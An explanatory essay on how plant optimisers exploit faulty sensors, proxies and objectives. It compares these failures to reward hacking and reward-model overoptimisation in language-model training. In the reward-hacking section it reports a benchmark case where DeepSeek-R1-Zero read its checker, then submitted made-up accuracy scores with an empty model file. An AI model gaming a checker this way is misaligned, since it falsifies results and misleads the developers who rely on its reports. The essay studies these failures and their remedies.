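# What industrial process control learned about controllers that exploit imperfect sensors and objectives

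## How a plant optimiser works and how it exploits a flaw

Industrial process control is the branch of engineering that keeps a plant's temperatures, pressures, flows and purities where its owners want them. Since the 1970s, refineries and chemical works have also used it for optimisation. A computer reads the plant's instruments, runs a mathematical model of the equipment, and adjusts flows and setpoints so that the plant earns as much as it can without crossing a limit. The dominant method is model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller uses the model to plan a series of moves, applies the first one, then measures again and replans.

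A controller of this sort depends on its sensors, its model and its economic objective, and none of them is exactly right. Most of the errors do little harm, but an optimiser searches for whatever raises its objective, and that can include errors. Engineers have been finding and partly fixing the resulting failures for about fifty years. People who train AI agents by reinforcement learning now meet similar failures, which they call reward hacking.

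### The layers of plant control

Several programs, running at different speeds, control a large plant. The lowest layer consists of valve loops, each of which holds a single flow, pressure, temperature or level at a setpoint. They usually use a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule, which moves the valve according to the current gap between reading and setpoint, the accumulated gap, and how fast the gap is changing. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) describes a typical plant in which these loops act every second.

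The MPC layer sits above the loops and acts about once a minute. It handles many variables together, because in a furnace or a distillation column a change in one flow disturbs several temperatures and purities. Controlled variables are the measured quantities that the controller must hold at a value or within limits. The controller does this by adjusting the manipulated variables, the ones it may move directly, which are usually the setpoints of valve loops. Many controlled variables have no setpoint and only need to stay between an upper and a lower limit, which leaves the controller some freedom to increase profit.

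Above MPC runs the real-time optimiser, a slower program that computes the most profitable steady operating point from a plant model. *Real-Time Optimization*, a chapter of the textbook *Process Dynamics and Control* by Seborg and colleagues (2011), gives the usual objective, with every term per unit of time:

profit = (product flows × product values) − (feed flows × feed costs) − operating costs

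The program waits until the plant has settled, screens the readings for gross errors, and refits model parameters such as heat-transfer coefficients. It then solves for the best setpoints and checks that the plant is still steady before sending them down. A single unit might get new targets every hour and a whole plant every day. The models can be very large. The one at ExxonMobil's olefins plant in Beaumont, Texas, uses some 200,000 variables and equations to set about 50 targets. Planning staff supply the prices. A hard-wired safety system is separate from all of these layers.

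### One cycle of the controller

Badgwell and Qin (2014) present the MPC algorithm in *Model-Predictive Control in Practice* as a sequence of three optimisation problems. Their earlier survey describes the calculation as three questions: where the process is and where it is heading, where it should settle, and how best to get it there.

At the start of each cycle, the controller reads the current values of its variables, including disturbances that it can measure but not adjust. Each measurement carries a status flag that marks the sensor as working or failed, but most products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed did not detect a sensor that was biased or drifting within its normal range.

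Next the controller corrects its prediction. The model runs in parallel with the plant, so it already has a figure for what each controlled variable should be at this moment. The controller computes

b = latest reading − model's prediction for now

and adds b to all its future predictions. If the model predicts 480 °C and the sensor reads 483 °C, the forecast for the next minute goes up by 3 °C, and so does the forecast for an hour from now. This is the bias update. It amounts to assuming that some unmeasured disturbance has shifted the temperature by 3 °C and will go on doing so for ever, which is crude, and for certain kinds of disturbance it makes the controller sluggish. For stable processes, though, it removes lasting offset: even with a somewhat wrong model, the reading ends up on target.

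*Model Predictive Control*, another chapter of the same textbook, cautions that the controller applies its limits to the corrected prediction, because it does not have future values of the true output. The true output can therefore break a limit while the corrected prediction stays within it.

The controller then computes steady targets by solving a smaller steady-state problem of its own at every cycle. The real-time optimiser may have sent it ideal values, but since then a valve may have opened fully or an operator may have changed a limit. Engineers can put an economic objective directly into this step, for instance by having the controller maximise a feed rate within the limits.

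With the targets fixed, the controller plans a series of moves, typically 5 to 20. It chooses the series that minimises a sum of penalties on the distance of the controlled variables from their desired path, any breach of their limits, the distance of the manipulated variables from their own targets, and abrupt movement. It then applies the first move and discards the rest, because a new reading arrives within the minute and carrying out the whole plan would mean ignoring that reading.

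### Why the money is at the limits

Suppose every extra tonne of feed earns the same amount. Profit then rises with feed until the plant reaches a limit, such as a pump's full capacity, a tube's maximum temperature or a product's maximum impurity. If the optimiser can adjust a second variable, it can usually keep gaining by moving along that limit until it reaches a corner, where another limit meets the first. This is a standard result of linear programming when the objective and limits are linear. Real plants are not linear, and a reactor whose yield peaks at a middling temperature may have its optimum well inside the limits. Still, the simple picture mostly holds in practice. Qin and Badgwell call it well known that the economic operating point of a process unit often lies where constraints intersect, and *Real-Time Optimization* puts the optimum on a constraint in most cases. Engineers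 call such a limit an active constraint, and moving it moves the best operating point.

Better control earns money by letting a plant run closer to its limits. Jacques Richalet and colleagues, who published the first description of MPC applications in 1976, argued that a steadier temperature brings little benefit unless the plant also moves its setpoint closer to a limit. If a temperature swings by 10 °C either way and must stay below 500 °C, the setpoint can be no higher than 490 °C. Cutting the swings to 3 °C allows a setpoint of 497 °C. Richalet's group reported gains of $150,000 a year on one refinery column, from a higher flow of its light product. Product quality works the same way, because a plant loses money when it sells something purer than the customer ordered.

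However, a setpoint of 497 °C leaves only a 3 °C margin for everything the controller cannot measure, compared with 10 °C under the worse controller.

### From Port Arthur to ranked constraints

Plants used computers to search for better operating points well before MPC. According to Nikolaou's *Model Predictive Controllers*, the first computer control system went online on 12 March 1959 at a Texaco refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The early programs optimised every few hours with steady-state models. By the early 1970s, faster computers could solve a problem with a dynamic model every few minutes. Nikolaou supposes that the 1973 energy crisis was a major reason refineries adopted this approach, because saving energy meant running close to constraints.

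A 1967 control textbook had outlined the idea, but industry made it work. Engineers at Shell Oil first applied their version, dynamic matrix control, in 1973, and Richalet's program IDCOM dates from the same year. Both handled limits in a rather improvised way. In 1983 Shell's engineers described a successor that included the limits explicitly in a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem with efficient solvers.

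That created a new problem, because a large disturbance could leave the controller with no solution that satisfied every limit. Softening all the limits together didn't solve this well, since the controller would then break each of them a little, including the most important ones. In the second half of the 1980s, the French firm Adersa and the American firm Setpoint released controllers with ranked constraints, which give up low-priority limits to keep high-priority ones. The vendors in Qin and Badgwell's survey reported roughly 4,500 applications of linear MPC by mid-1999, nearly 2,000 of them in refineries.

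### A heater with a faulty sensor

An invented heater, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, shows the basic failure. Feed passes through it at F tonnes per hour (t/h). The temperature of the heater's tube is T = 400 + 2F °C, and it must not exceed 500 °C, because hotter metal wears out sooner. Each tonne brings in a margin of $10. The controller's problem is therefore to

maximise 10F, subject to 400 + 2F ≤ 500.

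The answer is F = 50, with the tube at exactly 500 °C and a profit of $500 an hour. Raising the temperature limit by one degree would allow another half tonne an hour, worth $5.

Now suppose the temperature sensor develops a constant fault and reads 5 °C low. At F = 50 the tube is still at 500 °C, but the reading is 495. The model, which is perfect in this example, predicts 500. The bias update gives b = 495 − 500 = −5, so the corrected prediction becomes 395 + 2F. The steady-state calculation then gives 52.5 t/h as the largest feed that keeps this prediction at or below 500. If the controller may raise the feed by at most 0.5 t/h in each one-minute cycle, the feed reaches that value in five minutes.

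| | Before the fault | After the controller has responded |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | 50 t/h | 52.5 t/h |
| Sensor reading | 500 °C | 500 °C |
| True tube temperature | 500 °C | 505 °C |
| Reported profit | $500 an hour | $525 an hour |

Nothing looks worse on the control-room screen. The reading is at the limit but not above it, the corrected prediction matches the reading, and reported profit is up by $25 an hour. The extra profit is real in that the heater does process another 2.5 tonnes, but the reported figure doesn't include the cost of wear on the tube.

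The sensor fault affects the controller through the bias update. A reading 5 °C below the model's prediction could mean that the tube has cooled, perhaps because the fuel has changed, or that the sensor is wrong. The update treats every gap between reading and prediction as a real change in the plant. Without it, this controller would correctly have stayed at 50 t/h, but it would also not have responded to any real disturbance.

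The fault does damage only because the limit is active. If weak demand had held the feed at 40 t/h, the tube would be at 480 °C, the sensor would read 475 °C, and the error would do no harm. The direction of the error also matters. If the sensor read 5 °C high, the optimiser would cut the feed to 47.5 t/h, at a cost of $25 an hour. Plant managers tend to ask about lost production and are probably less curious about an unexplained gain.

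A plant controller or AI agent exploits a flaw in a sensor, model or objective when it gains on the measured objective through that flaw, whether or not it represents the flaw. The heater's controller has no variable for sensor error and no plan to profit from one. "Exploit" still applies because the faulty reading raised the tube's temperature only through the controller's search for profit. With the feed fixed at 50 t/h, the same faulty sensor would have left the tube at 500 °C.

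### The same fault in nuclear power stations

A fault similar to the heater's occurred at several American nuclear plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each reactor up to a fixed thermal power, and operators calculate the actual power partly from the flow of feedwater to the steam generators. The usual flow meter, a venturi, infers flow from the pressure drop across a narrowed section of pipe. Deposits build up in it and can distort the reading so that the reactor runs below its limit. According to the NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004*, operators at the Byron and Braidwood stations in Illinois began correcting their venturi readings in 1999 with an ultrasonic meter, which they thought was more precise, to recover the lost megawatts.

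Interference from nearby plant equipment could make the ultrasonic meter read low. The calculated power was then too low as well, so the operators appeared to have room to raise power. According to an inspection finding quoted in King (2006), *Leading Edge Flow Measurement (LEFM) OpE search info*, Byron's Unit 1 ran at up to 102.62% of its licensed power and Unit 2 at up to 101.88% at times between May 2000 and August 2003. At its highest, Unit 1 exceeded its limit by about 94 megawatts of heat. The inspectors also faulted the company for missing several chances to notice the problem. *SRXB Hot Topics* (2007), an internal NRC staff note, reports that this make of meter led six plants to exceed their licensed power.

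In a notice to reactor operators, the NRC (2007) rated the safety significance as low because the accident analyses include their own margins. For example, they normally assume that a reactor is running at 1.02 times its licensed power. Unit 1's peak exceeded that allowance, but the inspectors found no degradation of the fuel cladding.

People did the optimising here instead of an MPC program, but the pattern is the same. The company looked for a remedy because the venturis' error reduced output. The remedy had its own error, which increased output and took years to come to light. This could have happened without anyone deliberately ignoring the error, because a plant that aims for its limit will exceed it if the meter reads low.

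### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring procedure returns a number, the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Designers can seldom score exactly what they want, so they base the reward on something they can measure, such as whether a piece of software passes its tests. Reward hacking is getting a high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models on multi-step computer tasks that could be exploited in this way. One task was to train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its submission, inferred that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted made-up scores with an empty model file. Exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9% of runs across the models.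 R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, had the highest rate. DeepSeek-V3, which shares that base model but had different later training, had a rate of 0.6%. The two differ in more than reinforcement learning, so the comparison only suggests that reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate.

The heater and the language model have the same structure. In each, people want something (a tube that lasts, a working predictive model), and an optimiser acts on a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for it (the sensor reading, the checker's verdict). *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes proxy reward and true objective as diverging under optimisation pressure. The same happens in the heater, where the true temperature goes further past the real limit as the controller pushes harder against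 the measured one, up to the full size of the sensor's error. Unlike the heater's controller, the agents in Thaman's tests could inspect the checker, and in 72% of the exploit episodes the model wrote out a rationale for what it was doing. An optimiser can gain from a flaw without any such reasoning, as the heater's controller does.

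## Choosing a measurement to stand in for what is wanted

The heater's controller went wrong because its sensor was faulty. A proxy can also fail while every instrument reads correctly, because the relation between the measured quantity and the wanted one has changed. Often the controller itself causes the change. Anyone choosing a measurement therefore has to ask whether it tracks the goal now and whether it will still do so once a controller is optimising it.

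### Why plants control proxies

Product quality depends largely on composition, which is slow to measure. A distillation column, for example, is a tower that separates a mixture by boiling it. Vapour rises through a stack of trays, liquid runs down over them, and the lighter components collect at the top. To measure how much heavy material is in the top product, an operator can send a sample to the laboratory. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) gives typical sampling intervals of 8 or 24 hours. With a sample every 8 hours, a controller that acts once a minute would make 480 moves between results.

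An on-stream analyser automates the measurement, but the control consultant Myke King, in *Practical Process Control Part 20*, warns that analysers can be expensive, unreliable and slow. A thermometer on a tray is cheap and quick, and because a mixture's boiling point depends on its composition, the tray's temperature gives some indication of purity. Engineers either control that temperature directly or combine several readings in an inferential sensor, a formula that estimates an unmeasured quality from other measurements. In one of King's examples, an inferential sensor halves the delay before a quality controller can respond, which cuts off-specification product after a disturbance by a quarter. The analyser usually stays in service to keep the formula accurate.

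### Fitting the formula and correcting it

Most inferential sensors come from regression. An engineer collects past laboratory results, looks up the flows, temperatures and pressures at the time of each sample, and finds the coefficients that give the smallest squared error in

estimate = a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + bias.

In the industrial procedure that Lawrence and colleagues describe, people who know the process choose the inputs. Engineers remove outliers and gaps from the data, try a linear formula first, and test it on data they held back from the fitting. They then run the formula live for a while, without letting it control anything, and compare its output with new laboratory results. If it passes, it becomes the measuring device in a control loop.

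Laboratory samples go on correcting it after that. The traditional rule is

new bias = old bias + K × (laboratory result − estimate at the time of sampling),

with K typically around 0.35, so that one bad sample cannot shift the estimate too far. King, in *Practical Process Control Part 22*, considers this rule flawed, because part of every random laboratory error ends up in the estimate. King prefers to keep a running total of the errors. If they are random, the total wanders around a level. A steady slope means a persistent bias, and its steepness gives the size of the correction. Record-keeping matters too, since laboratory systems often log the scheduled sampling time instead of the actual one, and the engineer then compares the result with the wrong minute's estimate. *Automatic inferential bias adjustment* is the kind of task plants give real effort to: a 2017 thesis of that title set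 out to find the best correction rule for a critical variable at an alumina refinery.

### What happens when the controller moves the pressure

Suppose the temperature of one tray, in °C, follows

T = 100 + 2h + 5(P − 10),

where h is the impurity in per cent and P the pressure in bar. For years the operators have held the pressure at 10 bar. The last term is then zero, and the estimate (T − 100)/2 is exact. It would fit the historical data perfectly. Those data contain no information about the effect of pressure, because the pressure never moved.

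The plant now installs an optimiser that may adjust the pressure and must keep the estimated impurity at or below 3%. There is a legitimate reason to lower the pressure, since many mixtures then separate more easily and need less energy. At 9 bar everything on the tray boils 5 °C cooler. If the true impurity were still 3%, the tray would be at 101 °C and the estimate would be 0.5%. Because that is well below the customer's 3% limit, the controller lets more heavy material through until the estimate is back at 3%. The tray is then at 106 °C again, but the true impurity is 5.5%.

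| | Old operation | Lower pressure, old estimate | Lower pressure, compensated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 10 bar | 9 bar | 9 bar |
| Tray temperature | 106 °C | 106 °C | 101 °C |
| Estimated impurity | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| True impurity | 3% | 5.5% | 3% |

Each one-bar drop in pressure lets another 2.5 points of impurity go undetected. If heavy material sells at the product's price, the optimiser gains by lowering the pressure even when this saves no energy. It exploits this flaw even though both instruments are accurate.

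The repair is to put the missing variable into the formula:

estimate = (T − 100 − 5(P − 10))/2.

Engineers call this pressure compensation. Its accuracy depends on the coefficient. If the coefficient were set to 4 instead of the correct 5, the controller would settle at 3.5% impurity at 9 bar. The quality estimate now also depends on the pressure gauge, and if the gauge reads 0.2 bar high, the estimate is half a percentage point too low.

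Laboratory correction alone would be a poor substitute, because it applies a constant offset between samples while the pressure keeps changing. With K = 0.35 and a sample every eight hours, the true impurity would fall from 5.5% to 3.7% after three samples and to 3.2% after six, or two days. If the pressure then returned to 10 bar with the bias fully corrected, the column would make a needlessly pure product with 0.5% impurity.

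A regression fitted to historical data can even show an effect in the wrong direction. If operators add steam whenever the feed becomes harder to separate, the records will show high steam flow alongside high impurity, although extra steam reduces impurity. A regression that leaves out feed composition may therefore give steam a positive coefficient. It works as a monitor as long as the operators keep adjusting steam in the same way. But a controller acting on it would cut the steam to lower the estimated impurity, and the true impurity would rise.

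### A better fit can give worse control

Pannocchia, Leoni and Brambilla (2004), in *A Critical Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Property Estimators in Inferential Control*, measured how far an estimator's quality of control can differ from what its goodness of fit suggests. They simulated a 60-stage column and generated 61 runs by changing its product flow, heating, feed rate, feed composition and pressure one at a time. They fitted many estimators to these runs, each using the column's pressure and one tray temperature. They selected some for their fit and others for a low predicted error under control, then had a controller use the estimates to try to keep both products at 0.5% impurity while the feed composition changed.

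| Pair of estimators | Variance explained (top / bottom product) | Mean error under control, in percentage points (top / bottom) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, chosen for fit | 99.1% / 97.7% | 0.15 / 0.16 |
| Linear, chosen for fit | 57.3% / 56.6% | 0.04 / 0.06 |
| Nonlinear, chosen for control | 94.2% / 83.8% | 0.03 / 0.04 |
| Linear, chosen for control | 5.6% / 3.3% | 0.03 / 0.04 |

The estimators that explained almost none of the variance controlled purity about four to five times better than those that explained almost all of it. When the pressure is steady, holding an estimate constant amounts to holding a tray temperature constant. The formula's coefficients then matter little, and control depends on whether the chosen trays have the right temperatures when the products have the right purity, whatever the feed.

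Some of the nonlinear formulas had another defect. With one of them, the estimated impurity fell as the tray cooled to about 73.8 °C and rose again below that. A controller set to make a purer product could cool the tray past that point and then keep cooling it, raising the estimated impurity at every step. Changes in pressure also caused trouble, even though every estimator had pressure as an input, evidently because the formulas misrepresented its effect. After an 8% drop in pressure, three of the four pairs called for tray temperatures that the column could not reach together, so the controller would have kept adjusting the column without reaching them.

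Noise creates a similar conflict between monitoring and control. The best way to monitor a quantity with a noisy sensor is to shrink each reading towards the average. In a small example from *A New Class of Model-Based Static Estimators* (Ghadrdan, Grimholt and Skogestad, 2013), the best estimate for monitoring multiplies a very noisy signal by 0.074. A controller that brought that estimate to 1 would drive the real quantity to about 13.5. For control, the best multiplier in the example is 1, however noisy the sensor.

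R², the usual measure of fit, misses errors of this kind because it records only how closely two quantities move together. Doubling a formula's slope leaves it unchanged. King, in *Practical Process Control Part 21*, recommends a performance index instead:

φ = 1 − (mean squared error of the estimate) / (variance of the true property).

In King's three-point example, R² and φ both start at 0.75. Doubling the slope leaves R² at 0.75 but lowers φ to −2.57. A negative φ means acting on the estimate would make quality worse than leaving the process alone. King wants φ above about 0.85 before using an inferential sensor for control. But φ describes only the data used to calculate it, and the uncompensated estimate in the pressure example would have scored a perfect 1 on the old records.

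### The engineer's choices

The first defence is to choose inputs that have a physical reason to affect the quality, and to check that each coefficient has the sign that physics predicts. An example in King's *Practical Process Control Part 23* shows why this takes judgement. On one column, the difference between the temperatures of two nearby trays measured how well the column was separating its feed. The two temperatures moved together except at two points, which looked like outliers. Without those points the second thermometer seemed redundant, but an engineer who discarded them would have lost the information about separation in the conditions where the formula was most needed.

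The number of inputs to use is less settled. Andrew Weaver, a controls engineer at ExxonMobil, uses few so that the estimate withstands instrument problems. In *Composition Estimator in a Pilot-Plant Distillation Column Using Multiple Temperatures*, Mejdell and Skogestad used the temperatures of all 11 trays on a real column. Several temperatures can reveal a change in feed or pressure that a single temperature would miss, but each extra input adds an instrument that can fail.

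Good operators keep the product on target, so plant records contain little variation to learn from. King describes a butane column whose formula deserves very little confidence at a tray temperature of 92 °C, because there were too few data near that temperature. Engineers can fix this with a test run that deliberately moves the plant away from its usual conditions. In the pressure example, a day at 9.5 bar with a few laboratory samples would have revealed the missing term. Tests cost money and produce off-specification product, so they will never cover every condition. Engineers therefore add range checks that flag an estimate when its inputs leave the region covered by the data. They also regularly correct the estimates against laboratory results to account for slow changes such as an ageing catalyst.

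Plants often fall short of this. Audits by King's consultancy suggest that well over half of installed inferential sensors reduce their plant's profit. The consultancy's clients may not be typical, but the published record is not reassuring either. Only 13 of the 534 publications on data-driven methods that Lawrence and colleagues tabulated reported industrial use, though companies may well not publish their successes.

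### Goodhart's law and reward models

Economists and AI researchers know the general problem as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Reward models, which developers use to train language models, are a clear case of it. A developer who wants a language model to give helpful answers can't ask a person to grade each of the millions of answers produced in training. Instead, people compare a limited number of pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict their choices. This reward model gives each answer a score r, usually fitted so that

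probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

The language model in training, which researchers call the policy, then learns to produce answers with high scores.

A reward model is in effect an inferential sensor of human judgement. People's comparisons of answers serve as its laboratory samples, and the answers themselves as its historical data. Training the policy changes which answers occur, much as the optimiser changed the pressure. But nobody can write down the missing term for a reward model, because a text has countless features that might happen to correlate with approval, whereas a column has a few dozen relevant variables. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, a 2026 paper, shows a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

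*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example of how such a flaw can stay hidden. A model gives one of three answers, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives each of the better two 49% of the time and the worst 2%. The reward mixes true quality with a spurious feature that is so strong in the worst answer that it scores highest. The reward still looks informative in ordinary samples because the worst answer is so rare. Average quality starts at 0.74, but full optimisation against the reward would lower it to 0.4.

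### How proxy and true scores diverge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

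They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the original one. With d as its square root, the gain in gold score under best-of-n sampling followed

gain = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance it is back to zero, and beyond it the optimised policy is worse than the original. Larger proxies and more comparisons helped, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Simple noise does not explain the fall. If a proxy equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on it yields less than it promises, but still yields something. A decline suggests that the relation itself changes as the policy moves, as it did in the column.

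Newer models show the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with a reward from a cheap AI judge, which checked each answer against a written list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another company graded answers to a separate set of questions, which gave a "gold" score. On medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. The stronger judge has biases too, but a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises.

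Optimizing a proxy may not improve the real objective even at first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning lost 0.43 in accuracy on 320 held-out questions. It went from right to wrong on 141 of them and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers grew by 86 words and used more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy fell early in training, from 0.50 at step 15 to 0.33 at step 45, while the proxy reward improved.

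A reward model that does well on held-out comparisons may still be unsafe to optimise. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before scoring beat simpler ones on validation tests, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them. Pannocchia's group had found much the same with distillation columns.

### Which remedies help

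More data helps, with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the gain in true quality can be at most about

σ √(2 × min(K, log pM)).

Here M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence, σ the spread of true quality among answers, and p the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning resembles picking the best of n random draws from a bell curve, which lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons can inform the choice among at most 2M answers, and a divergence of K allows selection from about e^K of them. The smaller of these two numbers limits how much quality can improve. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising K by about 0.7.

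The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score followed the predicted curve closely. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the curve explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than its slow growth. If the formula held exactly with p = 1, the 500-fold increase in data would raise the ceiling by only about 40%. The experiments selected answers from fixed pools and did not train a policy. The labels came from the gold model, with at most random noise added, and the theory does not cover features that systematically mislead the labellers.

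Collecting fresh labels for a reward model is the counterpart of laboratory correction. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of collecting comparisons of the current policy's answers, retraining the reward model and optimising again. A 7-billion-parameter model stood in for the human labellers, and most configurations had eight random seeds. The gold score became negative at high divergence after one round but stayed positive after four, provided that each round restarted from the original policy. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest, perhaps because a reward model trained only on new data can stop penalising old exploits. The gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover, even with an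 improved reward model.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had earlier proposed combining several reward models. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging the models from successive rounds gave no significant gain over using the newest one when the models were small. Larger models benefited more and came close to the results of pooling the data. Combining models does not remove an error they all share, so an ensemble should help mainly where their errors differ.

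Yang and colleagues instead varied the target by leaving out a random selection of the criteria at each training step. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns its reward only some of the time. Dropping about half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average gold score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions, and by 2 points on medical ones. Dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none on the medical questions. The method is weaker when criteria nearly duplicate each other. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight. Removing such groups together improved the results further. Another method, which gave more weight to the most discriminating criteria, did worse than no intervention, possibly because it concentrated training on the criteria that the policy was already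 exploiting.

Dropout slowed the decline, but the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, and the peaks were about as high with dropout as without. Stopping near the peak would therefore have given much of the same benefit, but that requires a measurement that training does not optimise. A penalty on KL divergence is a cheaper substitute, and Gao and colleagues found that it acted much like early stopping. But it limits how far the policy moves, regardless of direction. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy had dropped by a third while the logged divergence was still below 0.01. That figure may not be on the same scale as Gao's, but a developer watching it alone would have had little warning. The stronger judge in Yang's experiments showed the decline as it happened. It cost 20 times as much as the training judge, which was too expensive for every answer but affordable every 20 steps.

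## Detecting sensors that read wrong

In the distillation example, every instrument was accurate, and the error came from the formula that used the readings. Often the instrument itself is wrong, as the heater's thermometer was. Instruments go wrong in several ways, and a check that catches one kind of fault can miss another.

### Four kinds of fault

Total failure is the easiest fault to detect. When a thermocouple burns out or a cable breaks, the signal jumps to a value that a working instrument would never send. Many instruments transmit 4 milliamps for the bottom of their range and 20 for the top, so a current of zero can only mean a fault.

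A frozen sensor keeps sending its last reading. This can happen when a data link stops updating or ice plugs the thin pipe that leads to a pressure gauge. The reading was correct when it froze, so it still looks plausible.

A drifting sensor's reading moves slowly away from the true value while staying inside its normal range. Suppose the heater's thermometer reads low by an additional 0.1 °C each day. The bias update absorbs the change, and the controller raises the feed by 0.05 t/h a day. After fifty days the tube is 5 °C over its limit, although no single reading looked odd.

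An instrument can also be working while the plant is in a state the instrument wasn't designed to measure. A gauge that covers only the bottom two metres of a tank can't show whether the tank holds three metres of liquid or thirty, and its reading may still look normal.

### A thermometer stuck at 498 °C

In the heater, a feed of F t/h gives a tube temperature of 400 + 2F °C. The limit is 500 °C and every tonne earns $10. Suppose the feed is 49 t/h and the thermometer, correctly reading 498 °C, freezes. The controller has 2 °C to spare, which is enough for 1 t/h more, and raises the feed to 50. The tube is now at its limit. But the reading is still 498 where the model predicts 500, so the bias update sets b to −2 and the controller again finds 2 °C to spare. At every cycle it computes

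next feed = present feed + (500 − 498)/2 = present feed + 1.

| Cycle | Feed | Reading | Bias b | True tube temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 t/h | 498 °C | 0 | 498 °C |
| 1 | 50 t/h | 498 °C | −2 | 500 °C |
| 2 | 51 t/h | 498 °C | −4 | 502 °C |
| 3 | 52 t/h | 498 °C | −6 | 504 °C |
| 10 | 59 t/h | 498 °C | −20 | 518 °C |

After ten one-minute cycles, the tube is 18 °C over its limit and getting hotter, while the screen shows 498 °C and a profit that has risen from $490 to $590 an hour. If the controller could change the feed by only 0.5 t/h per cycle, the tube would take twenty minutes to get that hot. A thermometer with a constant 5 °C error does limited damage because its reading still rises with the feed, so the controller stops when the tube reaches 505 °C. With a frozen reading, the controller keeps raising the feed until it reaches some other limit, such as the pump's capacity.

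The effect depends on the reading at which the thermometer freezes. If it froze at exactly 500 °C, the controller would leave the feed alone, and the fault would do no harm until something else changed the tube's temperature. If it froze at 502 °C, the controller would cut the feed by 1 t/h every minute, and the operators would soon look for the cause.

A real temperature signal jitters, so software can flag a reading that has varied by less than, say, 0.05 °C over ten minutes. Ten minutes is too long for this heater, and a shorter window would also flag healthy sensors when the process is steady. Software can also raise an alarm when the bias exceeds a limit. With a limit of 5 °C in either direction, the alarm would sound in the third cycle, with the tube at 504 °C. The thermometer that drifts by 0.1 °C a day would take more than fifty days to trigger it. A tight limit would cause frequent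 false alarms, because real disturbances also produce large biases.

### Working without the sensor

A controller must have a rule for what to do once a status flag marks a sensor as failed. Qin and Badgwell describe three products that let engineers class each controlled variable as critical or non-critical. Two of these, DMC-plus and RMPCT, switch off immediately when a critical reading fails. When a non-critical reading fails, they use the model's prediction instead and run without feedback on that variable. If the failure outlasts a set time, RMPCT drops the variable from its objective. Similarly, when an analyser is slow, controllers skip the bias update until a new result arrives, and they stop controlling the variable if too many cycles pass without one.

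If the sensor had been flagged as failed at 49 t/h, the heater's controller would have replaced the sensor's reading with the prediction 400 + 2F, gone to 50 t/h and stayed there. That is correct as long as the model is perfect. If a change of fuel then made the tube 8 °C hotter, nothing would correct the error, so the substitution needs a time limit.

Dropping the variable is risky because it can remove the only limit on the feed. Without the tube's temperature limit, an optimiser whose objective rewards throughput will raise the feed to the pump's capacity. A variable whose limit is active should therefore be critical, or its failure should at least block any further increase in feed. Switching the controller off leaves the valve loops holding their last setpoints and the operators in charge, but the plant loses the optimiser's profit, and operators may stop restarting a controller that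 switches off at every small fault.

All of these rules depend on the flag, which most of the surveyed products set only when a reading went beyond preset limits. Those products would not have flagged the thermometer stuck at 498 °C or the drifting one.

Those data are from 1999, so they are weak evidence about the products on sale today. Researchers have since worked on the missing faults. A thesis by Jämsä (2018) describes active fault-tolerant control, in which a fault detector can reconfigure the controller while the plant runs. In 2006 Kettunen and Jämsä-Jounela combined MPC with several statistical detectors and simulated drift and bias in one measurement of an oil-separating column. The combination countered both faults. One of the detectors used principal component analysis, which finds how readings normally move together and flags a set that doesn't fit. In the heater's normal records,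 temperature and feed lie on a straight line, and a reading of 498 °C at 59 t/h is 20 °C off it.

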